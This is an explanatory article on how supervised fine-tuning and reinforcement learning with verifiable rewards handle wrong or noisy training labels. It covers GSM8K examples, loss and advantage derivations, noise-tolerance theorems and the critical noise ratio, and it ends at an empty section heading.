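# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on noisy labels: when each follows the annotation errors

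## Labels, supervised fine-tuning and outcome rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning are two common ways to train a language model further after pretraining, the first stage in which it learns to predict text. In SFT, the developer supplies example outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure marks each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The example outputs, and often the answers used for scoring, come from people or other models, and some of them are wrong. The choice of method may affect how much of this error the model learns.

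One problem in GSM8K, a widely used dataset of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions, is to find the number of students in a class where two-thirds have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and 6 students have both. Doubling 6 gives 12 brown-eyed students, and 12 is two-thirds of 18, so the answer is 18. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) uses this problem to show how a wrong answer can arise. If the division by 2 is left out of the last step, 12 × 3/2, the solution ends in 36. Suppose that a training set contains the problem with 36 as its answer.

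SFT trains the model to write 36 by making the recorded solution, which omits a division, more probable. The model never attempts the question during this training, so it makes no difference whether it would have reached 18 by itself.

In reinforcement learning the model attempts the question itself, perhaps eight times. If all eight attempts end in 18, none matches the recorded answer of 36. They all score zero, and because the scores are equal, training on the question doesn't change the model. But if one attempt makes the same mistake as the recorded solution and ends in 36, it alone earns a reward, and training moves the model towards the mistake. The scoring procedure can avoid this by ignoring the recorded answer and testing the proposed class size directly. It takes two-thirds of the number, halves the result and checks whether that gives 6. An answer of 18 passes this test, but 36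 gives 12 and fails.

### What can be wrong with a label

The *ground truth* is the correct answer, here 18. The *label* (or annotation, or reference answer) is the answer in the dataset, here 36. Researchers sometimes call labels "ground truth". *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), for instance, describes a reward for agreement with "ground-truth answers", which in practice are the answers in the dataset. This is harmless as long as those answers are correct. *Label noise* is any difference between labels and ground truth across a dataset, and a little of it is normal. *KisMATH* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning in language models, sampled 1,000 problems at random from the test portion of GSM8K and found 11 with wrong answers and another 9 with ambiguous wording.

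A count of this kind leaves out the pattern of the errors, which matters a good deal here. *Random errors* scatter over many wrong answers. Misra and colleagues introduce six different errors into the class question and get 15.626, 24, 72, 3, 108 and 36. In a dataset with a mixture of such errors, no one mistake is much more common than the others. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) uses a purer case, replacing the answer with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000.

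*Systematic errors* repeat the same wrong answer or lean in the same direction. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), many GSM8K answer keys treat percentage growth and depreciation as linear, although a quantity that grows by a percentage each year compounds. A model can learn that mistake as a rule and apply it to new questions, whereas random integers contain no rule to learn. Labels written by other language models are a likely source of systematic error, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct an especially difficult kind by replacing the true answer with the wrong answer that the model in training gives most often.

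An *imprecise label* is close to the truth but not exact, such as a box drawn loosely around a car in a photograph or a timestamp half a second late. The term also covers a label that is one of several acceptable answers. Zhu and Kang describe mathematics problems that have more than one correct answer when the dataset holds only one. A computer program can be written correctly in an unlimited number of ways. In these cases the label is correct, and the harm comes from treating other correct answers as mistakes.

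Much of the older research on label noise concerned classification, where each label comes from a fixed list and researchers can estimate how often one class is mislabeled as another, such as a cat as a dog. That approach does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) observes that the wrong labels there form an open set with no clear boundaries between classes.

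### The supervised loss

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole output. Seen in this way, as a probability distribution over outputs for each input, the model is a *policy*, written π. If x is the question and y the label, then π(y | x) is the probability that the model, given x, produces exactly y. SFT minimises the *cross-entropy* loss:

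L = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The tokens of the label, in order, are y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the label, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. It is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. The formula doesn't include the ground truth, so if the label is 36 instead of 18, the loss works the same way and still pulls the model most strongly toward labels to which it assigns low probability.

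When the label y includes worked steps, the model learns those steps along with the answer. Misra and colleagues make use of this by corrupting the steps and the answer separately. An entry can have a faulty calculation followed by the correct answer, 18, or correct steps followed by a wrong number, and SFT trains on the error in both cases. The loss does not include the question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after pretraining, explains that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to predict only responses.

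### Outcome rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed output y with outputs that the model samples from its own policy, or *on-policy data*. An *outcome reward* is a score for a finished answer, and the *verifier* is the procedure that computes it. With oᵢ for the i-th sampled output and a for the recorded answer, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule:

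rᵢ = 1 if oᵢ is equivalent to a, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise

A verifier should accept any answer equivalent to the label, such as 0.5 when the label is 1/2. This kind of verifier extracts the final answer, which the model puts in an agreed place such as a box, and ignores the working above it. A faulty step in the recorded solution therefore doesn't affect the reward if the recorded answer is correct. A sampled solution can also receive full reward when its reasoning is bad but happens to reach the correct answer.

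*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which a rule or a test computes the outcome reward. Lambert, whose group coined the term, recalls that the name was originally going to include "ground truth", which is narrower than "verifiable". To check the sum of the primes below 20, a verifier compares the model's answer with the stored answer, 77. To check a program for Fibonacci numbers, it runs the program on a few inputs and inspects the outputs, so any program that behaves correctly will pass.

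A reward of 1 means little in isolation, because on an easy question every attempt may earn it. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the RLVR algorithm in many of the experiments on noisy labels, therefore compares several answers to the same question. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question. For a group of n answers, each one receives an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

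The numerator is the distance between the answer's reward and the group's average. The denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Take eight answers, of which the verifier accepts two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight, that answer's advantage rises to 2.65: a lone accepted answer gets the hardest push. If it accepts all of them or none, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group supplies no signal. (A small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero.)

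The full algorithm limits changes to the model in two ways. Clipping stops an update from pushing an answer's probability much further once it has moved a set distance in the desired direction. The algorithm also penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, although Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now switch this penalty off.

### The claim

The claim under examination is that SFT raises the probability of every label, including wrong ones, while reinforcement learning raises the probability only of outputs that the model itself produces and the verifier accepts. The model would therefore learn the error in a wrong label through reinforcement learning only if it sometimes produced the same wrong answer on its own and the verifier accepted it.

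This claim about mechanism does not imply that the model learns the right answer to a mislabelled question, since a verifier that relies on the label will reject that answer. It also does not imply that training on noisy rewards works about as well as training on clean ones. Zhu and Kang call that much stronger claim the "noise robustness hypothesis", attribute it to several recent papers, and dispute it.

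SFT also usually passes over its data only once or twice, whereas RLVR, by Lambert's account, can revisit the same few examples hundreds or thousands of times. If a wrong label has no effect on the first visit because no sampled answer matches it, later samples have many more chances to match it.

### Three set-ups

A claim such as "reinforcement learning tolerates bad data" can refer to three different setups, and evidence from one does not settle whether the claim is true of the others.

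In the *shared-label* set-up, SFT trains on the same faulty annotation that the RL verifier compares sampled answers with. Zhu and Kang write the reward as R(τ, a), a function of the output τ and the annotation a. If a is wrong, the reward is wrong even when the comparison is flawless. They treat defects in the comparison rule R as a separate problem, often one of ordinary engineering. Of the three set-ups, this one tests the claim most directly, because both methods can start from the same recorded answer and differ in how they use it.

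In the *independent-check* set-up, the reward does not depend on the label that SFT would use. DeepSeek-AI mixed the two arrangements when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any SFT. For mathematics problems, a rule checked the final answer against the recorded one, while for programming contests, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. If an SFT dataset for those contests contained a faulty program, good test cases would expose the fault in any copy of it, so reinforcement learning would not reinforce the copy.

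If reinforcement learning outperforms SFT under these conditions, the result is hard to interpret because both the method and the quality of the information have changed. A developer with a reliable test could also use it to remove the faulty programs before SFT. The test itself may have faults, since people write test cases too. Zhu and Kang count insufficient test coverage in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, among real-world annotation errors. The benefit of an independent test is only that its errors need not coincide with the errors in the labels.

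In the *clean follow-up* set-up, a model goes through SFT on noisy data and then reinforcement learning on clean data. Misra and colleagues, for example, corrupt the GSM8K solutions for SFT, then run GRPO on the uncorrupted dataset. Because the GRPO stage contains none of the planted errors, the experiment tests whether reinforcement learning can repair the effects of noisy SFT, not how it responds to wrong labels. Lambert similarly advises that models can recover from some noise in their fine-tuning data when further training stages follow. A comparison with a second round of SFT on the same clean data would help show whether the recovery is due to reinforcement learning in particular.

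### Errors in the test set

Label errors in test questions can also distort any comparison between the methods. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) found that label errors in common benchmarks hide failures that models still have. The Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second highest among the models compared on GSM8K after the flawed questions were revised.

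Random errors in a test set mostly lower the scores of models that answer the affected questions correctly, so on average they shrink a real gap between models without reversing it. Systematic errors can reverse the gap or hide it. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the 100 about percentage growth are all labelled with straight-line answers. A model that answers every question correctly scores 900. A model that has learned the straight-line rule and gets everything else right scores 1,000, so the worse model appears better. If the second model also fails 100 of the remaining questions, both models score 900, even though the first answers all 1,000 questions correctly and the second only 800.

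If SFT follows annotation errors more closely than reinforcement learning does, the errors it reproduces will count as correct answers on a test set with the same errors. This risk is greatest when the training and test labels come from the same annotators, as they often do when someone splits a single dataset in two.

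## Theory: what each objective does with a wrong label

When a question has one exact label, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both raise the probability p that the model gives that label. SFT maximises log p, while reinforcement learning maximises p, which is the expected reward. The logarithm alone is enough to make a wrong label affect the two methods differently. In practice, reinforcement learning must also estimate its gradient from a handful of samples, which has separate effects.

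### Where each objective leads

Suppose that a dataset contains the same question many times, with labels that disagree. (Many similar questions that the model can't tell apart would do just as well.) Let mₖ be the share of labels that give answer k, and πₖ the model's probability for that answer. Averaged over the labels, the objectives are:

cross-entropy: minimise −Σ mₖ log πₖ

expected reward: maximise Σ mₖ πₖ

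Moving a small amount of probability δ from answer j to answer k reduces the cross-entropy by about δ(mₖ/πₖ − mⱼ/πⱼ). Such moves therefore lower the cross-entropy as long as k has more labels per unit of probability than j, until the two ratios are equal. Because the label shares and the probabilities each add up to 1, equal ratios across all answers mean that πₖ = mₖ for every answer, so the model reproduces the distribution of the labels, including the errors.

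The same move raises the expected reward by δ(mₖ − mⱼ), however much probability k already has. Shifting probability towards the more frequent label therefore always increases the reward, so the optimum puts all the probability on the most frequent label. *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) derives both results as the two ends of a single family of losses.

Suppose 60% of a question's labels are A and 40% are B, and A is correct. A model at the cross-entropy optimum answers A in 60% of samples, so its accuracy is 60%. A model at the expected-reward optimum always answers A, so its accuracy is 100%. If B is correct instead, the cross-entropy model is still right 40% of the time, while the expected-reward model is always wrong.

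| Optimum | Sampled accuracy if A is true | Sampled accuracy if B is true | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60% | 40% | A |
| Expected reward | 100% | 0% | A |

If the user takes the model's single most likely answer (last column) instead of a random sample, both models answer A, so they are right or wrong together. The expected-reward objective moves all the probability onto the majority answer without extracting any extra information from the labels.

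Sampling does more damage in long answers because small error rates accumulate. Suppose a solution has ten steps and annotators have an independent 5% chance of making an error at each one. About 60% of the labels are correct throughout (0.95¹⁰), and a model that matches their distribution will sample a fully correct solution equally often. If the model instead chooses the most likely continuation at every step, it gives the correct solution every time.

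If A and B are both acceptable answers, the two optima are equally accurate, but only the cross-entropy model keeps the variety in the labels.

### How hard a label pulls

Training often stops well before either optimum, so the speed at which a model learns a wrong label matters too. A convenient scale for measuring this is the logit gap, z = log(p/(1 − p)). It compares the model's raw score for the label with its scores for all other answers combined. A gap of 0 means even odds. Since p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a small rise in the gap changes the two objectives at these rates:

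expected reward: dp/dz = p(1 − p)

log-probability: d(log p)/dz = (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Both objectives push the gap in the same direction, towards the label. They differ in how hard they push.

| Label | p | Cross-entropy weight, 1 − p | Expected-reward weight, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the model finds it unlikely | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Wrong, and the model gives it half the time | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
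| Right, and the model finds it likely | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the label's logit is about five times as large for the wrong label at p = 0.01 as for the right label at p = 0.8. Under expected reward, it is about one sixteenth as large. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that reinforcement learning is less exposed to annotation errors, but it depends on the model giving the wrong label a low probability. If the model already gives the wrong label half the time (middle row), that label has a larger gradient than the right label at 0.8 under both objectives.

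The weights depend only on p, so a *correct* label at p = 0.01, on a question the model has not yet learned to solve, gets the same weight of 0.0099 as the wrong one. The weighting therefore protects against wrong labels only to the extent that the model's existing predictions are accurate.

A small weight also delays learning without preventing it. If one example is trained in isolation and its gap rises at a rate equal to its weight, the label's probability takes about 5.6 units of time to rise from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 under cross-entropy and 108 under expected reward, about 19 times as long. From a starting probability of 0.0001, the ratio is nearly 1,000. A long enough run will overcome the expected-reward delay from 0.01, but the delay from 0.0001 is effectively permanent.

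### Mean absolute error and the noise-tolerance theorem

Researchers on classification studied the expected-reward objective under another name years before RLVR. The mean absolute error (MAE) of a prediction adds up the distances between the model's probabilities and the label, which counts as 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for every other. The labelled answer contributes 1 − p. The others contribute their total probability, which is also 1 − p. Hence:

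MAE = 2(1 − p), so p = 1 − MAE/2

With one exact label, expected reward is therefore one minus half the mean absolute error, so maximising expected reward minimises that error. If a verifier accepts several outputs as equivalent, the identity still holds with p as their combined probability.

The identity lets us apply a theorem on label noise from *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017). The paper calls a loss *symmetric* if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant, whatever the model predicts. For MAE the sum is always 2K − 2. For cross-entropy it varies with the prediction and has no upper limit. The theorem assumes *uniform* noise, in which a label is wrong with probability η and every wrong answer is equally likely to replace the right one. If η is below (K − 1)/K, the model that minimises a symmetric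 loss on clean labels also minimises it on noisy ones.

The proof takes two lines. Let R be a model's average loss on clean labels. On noisy labels, the model incurs the loss for the right answer with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the loss for one of the K − 1 wrong answers. By symmetry, the losses for the wrong answers sum to C minus the loss for the right one, so:

noisy loss = (1 − η)R + (η/(K − 1))(C − R)

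= Cη/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))R

The first term is the same for every model, and the limit on η keeps the factor in front of R positive, so the noisy loss ranks models in the same order as the clean loss.

With ten possible answers and 40% uniform noise, the average reward on noisy labels is 0.044 plus 0.556 times the true accuracy. If a model improves from 50% to 60% true accuracy, its average reward rises from 32.2% to 37.8%. The noise lowers the reward and shrinks the differences between models, but a more accurate model still gets a higher average reward.

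With ten possible answers, the limit is 90%, where the right answer is no more common among the labels than each wrong one. A mathematics question can have thousands of conceivable answers, and for errors like Zhu and Kang's random integers between 1 and 1,000, the limit would be about 99.9%.

Other kinds of noise need stricter conditions. If the noise rate varies from example to example but the wrong answers stay equally likely, the rate must be below (K − 1)/K for every example, and some available model must achieve zero loss on clean data. When the lowest achievable clean loss is a positive number ρ, Ghosh and colleagues prove only that training on the noisy labels gives a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − Kη/(K − 1)), where η is now the highest noise rate of any example. With ten classes and a highest rate of 60%, this bound is three times ρ.

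Robustness to class-conditional noise, in which annotators confuse some answers more than others, also requires zero loss on clean data and a cap on the loss, which MAE meets. Within each class, the right label must be more common than any single wrong one. This condition holds if annotators label 40% of cats as dogs and the rest correctly, but fails if they label 55% as dogs.

Symmetry is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary, so the theorem does not rule out cross-entropy, as many readers thought it did. In *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, Novello and Tonello (2025) correct this reading and prove that cross-entropy, though not symmetric, tolerates uniform noise up to the same limit of (K − 1)/K. Tolerance here means that the model's top answer is as accurate as it would have been with clean labels. Uniform noise turns an answer's clean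 probability q into a label share of (1 − ηK/(K − 1))q + η/(K − 1). The factor in front of q is the one in the proof above, and while it is positive, the order of the answers stays the same. A model that matches the noisy distribution exactly therefore still ranks the right answer first.

By the theorem, cross-entropy and expected-reward models do equally well when data is unlimited, noise is uniform and each model outputs its most likely answer. When answers are sampled under the same noise, the cross-entropy model still produces wrong ones, but the expected-reward model does not.

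A loss need not be exactly linear in p for its minimizer to concentrate on the right answer. In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure the ratio between a loss's steepest and shallowest slope as p runs from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1 for MAE and infinite for cross-entropy. They prove that minimizing a loss puts all the weight on the true answer if this ratio is at most the frequency of the right label divided by that of the most common wrong one. For ten classes and 80% uniform noise, these frequencies are 20% and 8.9%, so the ratio can be as high as 2.25. The loss −log(p + 0.8) has a ratio of exactly 2.25, and the added constant keeps its slope finite as p approaches zero. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the stricter requirement of symmetry and gives a general method for converting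 non-symmetric losses into symmetric ones.

### Finite data and memorisation

All of these results compare optima over an unlimited supply of labels, but real training sets are finite and often have only one label per question. Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem to finite samples, but only for models of finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. If the sampling error is at most ε, the extra error on clean data is at most ε/(1 − ηK/(K − 1)). At 80% noise with ten classes this is 9ε, so a noisy dataset needs to be much larger than a clean one to give the same guarantee. The guarantee is of little use for large neural networks, because ε is small only when the examples far outnumber the VC dimension, and such networks can fit random labels.

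A model with that much capacity can learn the label of each question separately. It then memorises every error, and reaches both zero cross-entropy on the training set and a training reward of 1. The averaging in the 60/40 example happens only if the model has to give similar questions the same answer. If it can tell them apart, the two objectives have the same optimum, which reproduces the wrong labels.

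The two objectives still differ in timing. A network that learns the general pattern first will then assign low probability to the wrong labels, because they contradict it. At that point the cross-entropy weight on them is close to 1 and the expected-reward weight is close to 0. Osband calls such examples lost causes and uses a simplified model to show how much of the training they can take up. In the model, a learner divides a fixed budget of progress among one example at even odds and M lost causes, and cross-entropy gives the example at even odds at most 1/(M + 1) of the budget. In Osband's image-classification tests, a network trained with cross-entropy memorised flipped labels late in the run.

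Expected reward has the opposite problem. It gives little weight to hard correct labels, for the same reason that it gives little weight to wrong ones. Suppose that one correct label has a gap of 4, which is a probability of 98%, and another has a gap of −8, or 0.03%, and that the learner can make 8 units of progress in total. The best plan is to use all 8 on the second label, which raises its probability to 50%. Following the expected-reward gradient instead captures only about 7% of the available gain, because the learner uses the first 4 units on the label that was already almost certain.

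This weakness is well known from work on MAE. Ghosh and colleagues warned that MAE's gradient saturates quickly, which slows training. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that MAE can perform poorly with deep networks and large datasets, and proposed a family of losses between MAE and cross-entropy as a compromise. Ignoring improbable labels makes training more robust to annotation errors, but it does more harm when more of those labels are correct.

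### Systematic error

Each of the conditions above requires the right answer to be the most common label for the kind of question at hand. Systematic errors can violate this requirement even when they are rare in the dataset as a whole. Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions, and the 100 on percentage growth all have straight-line answers, the mistake found in many GSM8K answer keys. The overall noise rate is only 10%, far below any limit in the theorems, but every label on the growth questions follows the wrong rule, so both objectives teach it. In theory, a dataset with 80% uniform noise over ten answers would be safer, because the right answer would still be the most common label for every kind of question.

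When a wrong answer has a majority of the labels but not all of them, expected reward does worse than cross-entropy. In the 60/40 example with B true, the cross-entropy model still gives the right answer in 40% of samples, and a later stage of training could reinforce it. The expected-reward optimum never gives the right answer, so later training would have no correct samples to reinforce. Changing the loss doesn't help in this case, because the information about which answer is right has to come from outside the labels.

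### The strength of the starting model

If a model's own probabilities protect it from wrong labels, the better objective should depend on how accurate those probabilities are. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this for SFT. It compares the usual loss, −log p, with −p, where p is the model's probability for each token of the label. Summing token probabilities is not the same as rewarding a complete answer, but the two losses give each token the familiar weights 1 − p and p(1 − p), respectively. The theorem compares how quickly the losses raise the model's probability for the *true* token at the very start of training.

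The theorem covers two extremes. A weak model spreads its probability evenly over all V tokens in its vocabulary. A strong model gives the true token and the labelled token together a probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. According to the theorem, −log p is faster for the weak model and −p is faster for the strong one. Before Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on mathematics, each model gave a probability above 0.55 to between 73% and 81% of the training tokens. Nearer the weak extreme, models gave an average probability of about 0.01 to the tokens of puzzles built from letters drawn in text characters.

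When a weak model gives all V tokens equal probability, a step towards a right label helps V − 1 times as much as an equal step towards a wrong label hurts. Pushing hard on every label is therefore better unless the noise rate exceeds (V − 1)/V, the same limit as in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem.

For the strong model, the effect of a wrong label depends on which answer loses probability to it. If the true answer has probability 0.6 and the wrong label 0.2, a step towards the wrong label lowers the probability of the true answer. If the true answer and the wrong label have 0.1 each and a third answer has 0.8, the step mostly lowers the probability of the third answer, and the true answer gains slightly. A wrong label does the most harm to a model that already leans towards the true answer, and the gentler loss helps in that case.

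The full theorem in the appendix includes a condition that the short statement omits. For the strong model, −p is faster than −log p only if the noise rate is above some threshold. With entirely clean labels, −log p is faster for the strong model too. The advantage of −p therefore depends on both a strong model and noisy labels. This fits Li and colleagues' tests on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where −log p did slightly better than −p with clean labels and far worse after they added errors.

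The theorem covers only the first instant of training and assumes that every token has exactly one true value. The full version also requires that the two losses differ at most ten times as much on improbable labels as on probable ones. For −log p and −p, the example Li and colleagues give, the factor is twenty, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover that pair. The result is better treated as an account of the mechanism, with the experiments as the evidence.

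### Learning from logged rewards

So far both objectives have used the same labels. Reward-based learning has a much clearer theoretical advantage when the rewards are trustworthy and only the demonstrations are flawed. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for tasks with many steps, such as a robot picking up an object. Behavioural cloning, the counterpart to SFT in these tasks, copies the actions in a log. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a log, with no new attempts at the task, but it uses the reward recorded for each step as well as the actions.

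Let D measure the mismatch between the log and ideal behaviour. It equals 1 if the log comes from a perfect expert and grows as the log covers less of what such an expert would do. H is the effective number of steps in the task, S the number of situations that can arise and N the size of the log. With the best possible total reward set at 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds on how far each method falls short are:

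cloning: (D − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(DSH/N) + DSH/N

The first term for cloning does not contain N, so more data from the same source does not reduce it; it only gives a more exact copy of the same flawed behaviour. If D is 1.01 and the task has 40 steps, that term stays at 0.2. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink towards zero as the log grows.

Reinforcement learning loses its advantage when the demonstrations are perfect (D = 1). Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a shortfall smaller than about SH/N, which cloning already achieves. When demonstrations are nearly perfect, reinforcement learning can still do better than cloning if only a few moments in the task are critical. For example, a robot arm must close its grip precisely, but it can approach the object along many paths, and rewards show that most of them are good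 enough.

Noisy demonstrations can even help. If the log includes enough examples of every situation that an ideal policy often encounters, the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning grows with √H, where H is the number of steps in the task. The shortfall of cloning grows with H, even when the cloned demonstrations come from an expert. For a 100-step task, these factors are 10 and 100. Because the mistakes in the log come with correct rewards, the policy can learn from them what to avoid and how to recover.

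In simulated robot tasks, Kumar and colleagues trained policies by cloning expert data and by offline reinforcement learning on an equal amount of noisy data. On a task of opening a drawer and grasping an object, cloning succeeded 33.2% of the time and reinforcement learning 92.4%. On a longer task that began with moving an obstacle, cloning succeeded 14.5% of the time and reinforcement learning 85.7%. But the reinforcement learning needed careful tuning. When both methods used expert data, the untuned version often did no better than cloning, and sometimes did much worse.

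They also consider giving cloning access to the rewards simply by discarding the low-scoring demonstrations and copying the rest. This reduces the mismatch D, but by their analysis the filtered version still falls short in proportion to H, and it throws away the failures from which reinforcement learning could have learned.

These results assume the independent-check set-up. The bounds would not apply if the same annotators had recorded both the demonstrations and the rewards and had marked their own errors as successes. The benefit for long tasks disappears when the task is a single choice among answers, because H is then 1 and √H equals H. The bound for cloning still includes its permanent term, which is (D − 1)/2 in this case.

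## Theory: how a wrong reference answer turns into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label affects training only when the verifier compares it with the model's own answers. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, the label is 15, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples eight answers.

If none of the eight answers is 15, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however many of them were right. If five are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, the verifier accepts only the two 15s. The table compares the resulting advantages with those the correct label would have given.

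| Answer | Samples | Advantage if the label is 15 | Advantage if the label is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15 (wrong) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

With the wrong label, training makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely, and it treats 12 no better than 9.

Once some answers in the group match a wrong label, it also pushes about as hard as a correct one. If a share q of the group matches the label, each matching answer has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each other answer has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)). Their average effect on the label's logit gap is √(q(1 − q)), the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the wrong label gives a push of 0.43 towards 15, and the correct label would have given a push of 0.48 towards 12.

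Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the expected-reward objective's protection against unlikely labels. Without the division, the gradient on a wrong label at p = 0.01 is one sixteenth of the gradient on a right label at p = 0.8. With it, the ratio rises to an average of about one thirteenth for groups of eight, one sixth for groups of 64, and close to one quarter for very large groups. The protection shrinks with group size because a lone match gets a larger advantage in a larger group, 2.65 among eight answers and 7.9 among 64.

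### Active and inactive wrong labels

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* defines a wrong label as *inactive* if the model has zero probability of producing it, and *active* if the probability is above zero. If the label is inactive, the samples drawn for its question are wasted because none of them can match it. If the label is active, the model can produce the wrong answer and be rewarded for it, which pulls the model towards the error.

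Taken literally, this definition makes almost every wrong label active, because a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. In practice, whether a label is active depends on how many answers the model samples. The chance that at least one of eight sampled answers matches the label is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. When p = 0.01, this is 7.7% on one visit to the question, and a match is almost certain after 100 visits. When p = 0.0001, the chance is 0.08% on one visit and 7.7% after 100. A label that looks inactive early in a long run can therefore become active later. The probability p also changes as the model trains on other questions.

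Whether a label is active therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. A random integer between 1 and 1,000 will be inactive for most models on most questions. A label calculated without a necessary division is more likely to be active, because a model may make the same mistake. So systematic errors are probably active more often than random ones, especially when another language model wrote the labels.

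A correct label also gives no reward if the model never produces the right answer, so reinforcement learning can't learn from it. SFT can teach an answer that the model would never have found, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Help from clean questions

A model can improve on a mislabelled question without any useful reward from it, because all questions share the same parameters. Learning to carry a remainder on one problem helps with others. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* includes a theorem about when this help outweighs the pull of active wrong labels. It follows the quantity

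L = log(π(true answer) / π(wrong label))

on a mislabelled question. In the eight-answer group, the estimate of L is log(5/2), or 0.92. If L rises, the true answer is pulling away from the label.

The theorem assumes that L is above zero at the start, so that the model already prefers the true answer to the label. It also assumes that an update towards the right answer on a clean question raises the right answer on a mislabelled one. The strength of this carry-over, γ, is a lower bound on the average dot product of the two gradients, and it must be positive. Finally, the learning rate must be small, the groups large enough to keep sampling error down, and clipping negligible. Let ρ be the share of mislabelled questions, and let G_c and G_n be the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled questions. The average drift of L is then

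γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

The clean questions supply the positive part and the wrong labels the negative part. The two cancel at the critical noise ratio:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Below this ratio, L rises early in training with high probability, while above it L falls and the model increasingly follows the wrong labels. If the advantages are equally large on both kinds of question, the critical ratio is 50% for γ = 1, 33% for γ = 0.5 and 9% for γ = 0.1.

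The proof is less informative than it looks because it assumes the formula for the drift, then shows that sampling error is too small to reverse the drift's sign. The paper checks the carry-over between questions only indirectly, through a rise in accuracy on mislabelled questions, so the formula can't predict the critical ratio for a particular model. The formula also uses a single term for all wrong labels. But if shared parameters carry a skill from one question to another, they should also carry a repeated mistake, so training should tolerate fewer systematic errors than random ones.

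Another version of the theorem adds the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which lowers the critical ratio. This result is doubtful because the model and its reference copy are usually identical at the start of training. The penalty therefore has no effect on L at that point, but the formula applies it at full strength from the first step.

The behaviour that the theorem is meant to explain appears in experiments. The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 800 mathematics questions, half of them mislabelled, and took the model's most common sampled answer to each question as its prediction. Early in training, accuracy against the true answers rose on both clean and mislabelled questions, to over 60% with active wrong labels and over 70% with inactive ones. The paper calls this pattern *early correctness coherence* and bases a method of replacing suspect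 labels on it. Later in training, accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind accuracy on the clean ones.

The formula suggests a reason for the later gap, although the theorem covers only the early phase. Once the model answers a clean question correctly in every sample, the advantages for that question are zero, so G_c shrinks as training succeeds. Active wrong labels keep producing nonzero advantages as long as the model gives a mixture of answers. The critical ratio therefore falls during the run, and a noise level that was harmless at first can later exceed it.

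### Accurate rewards from wrong labels

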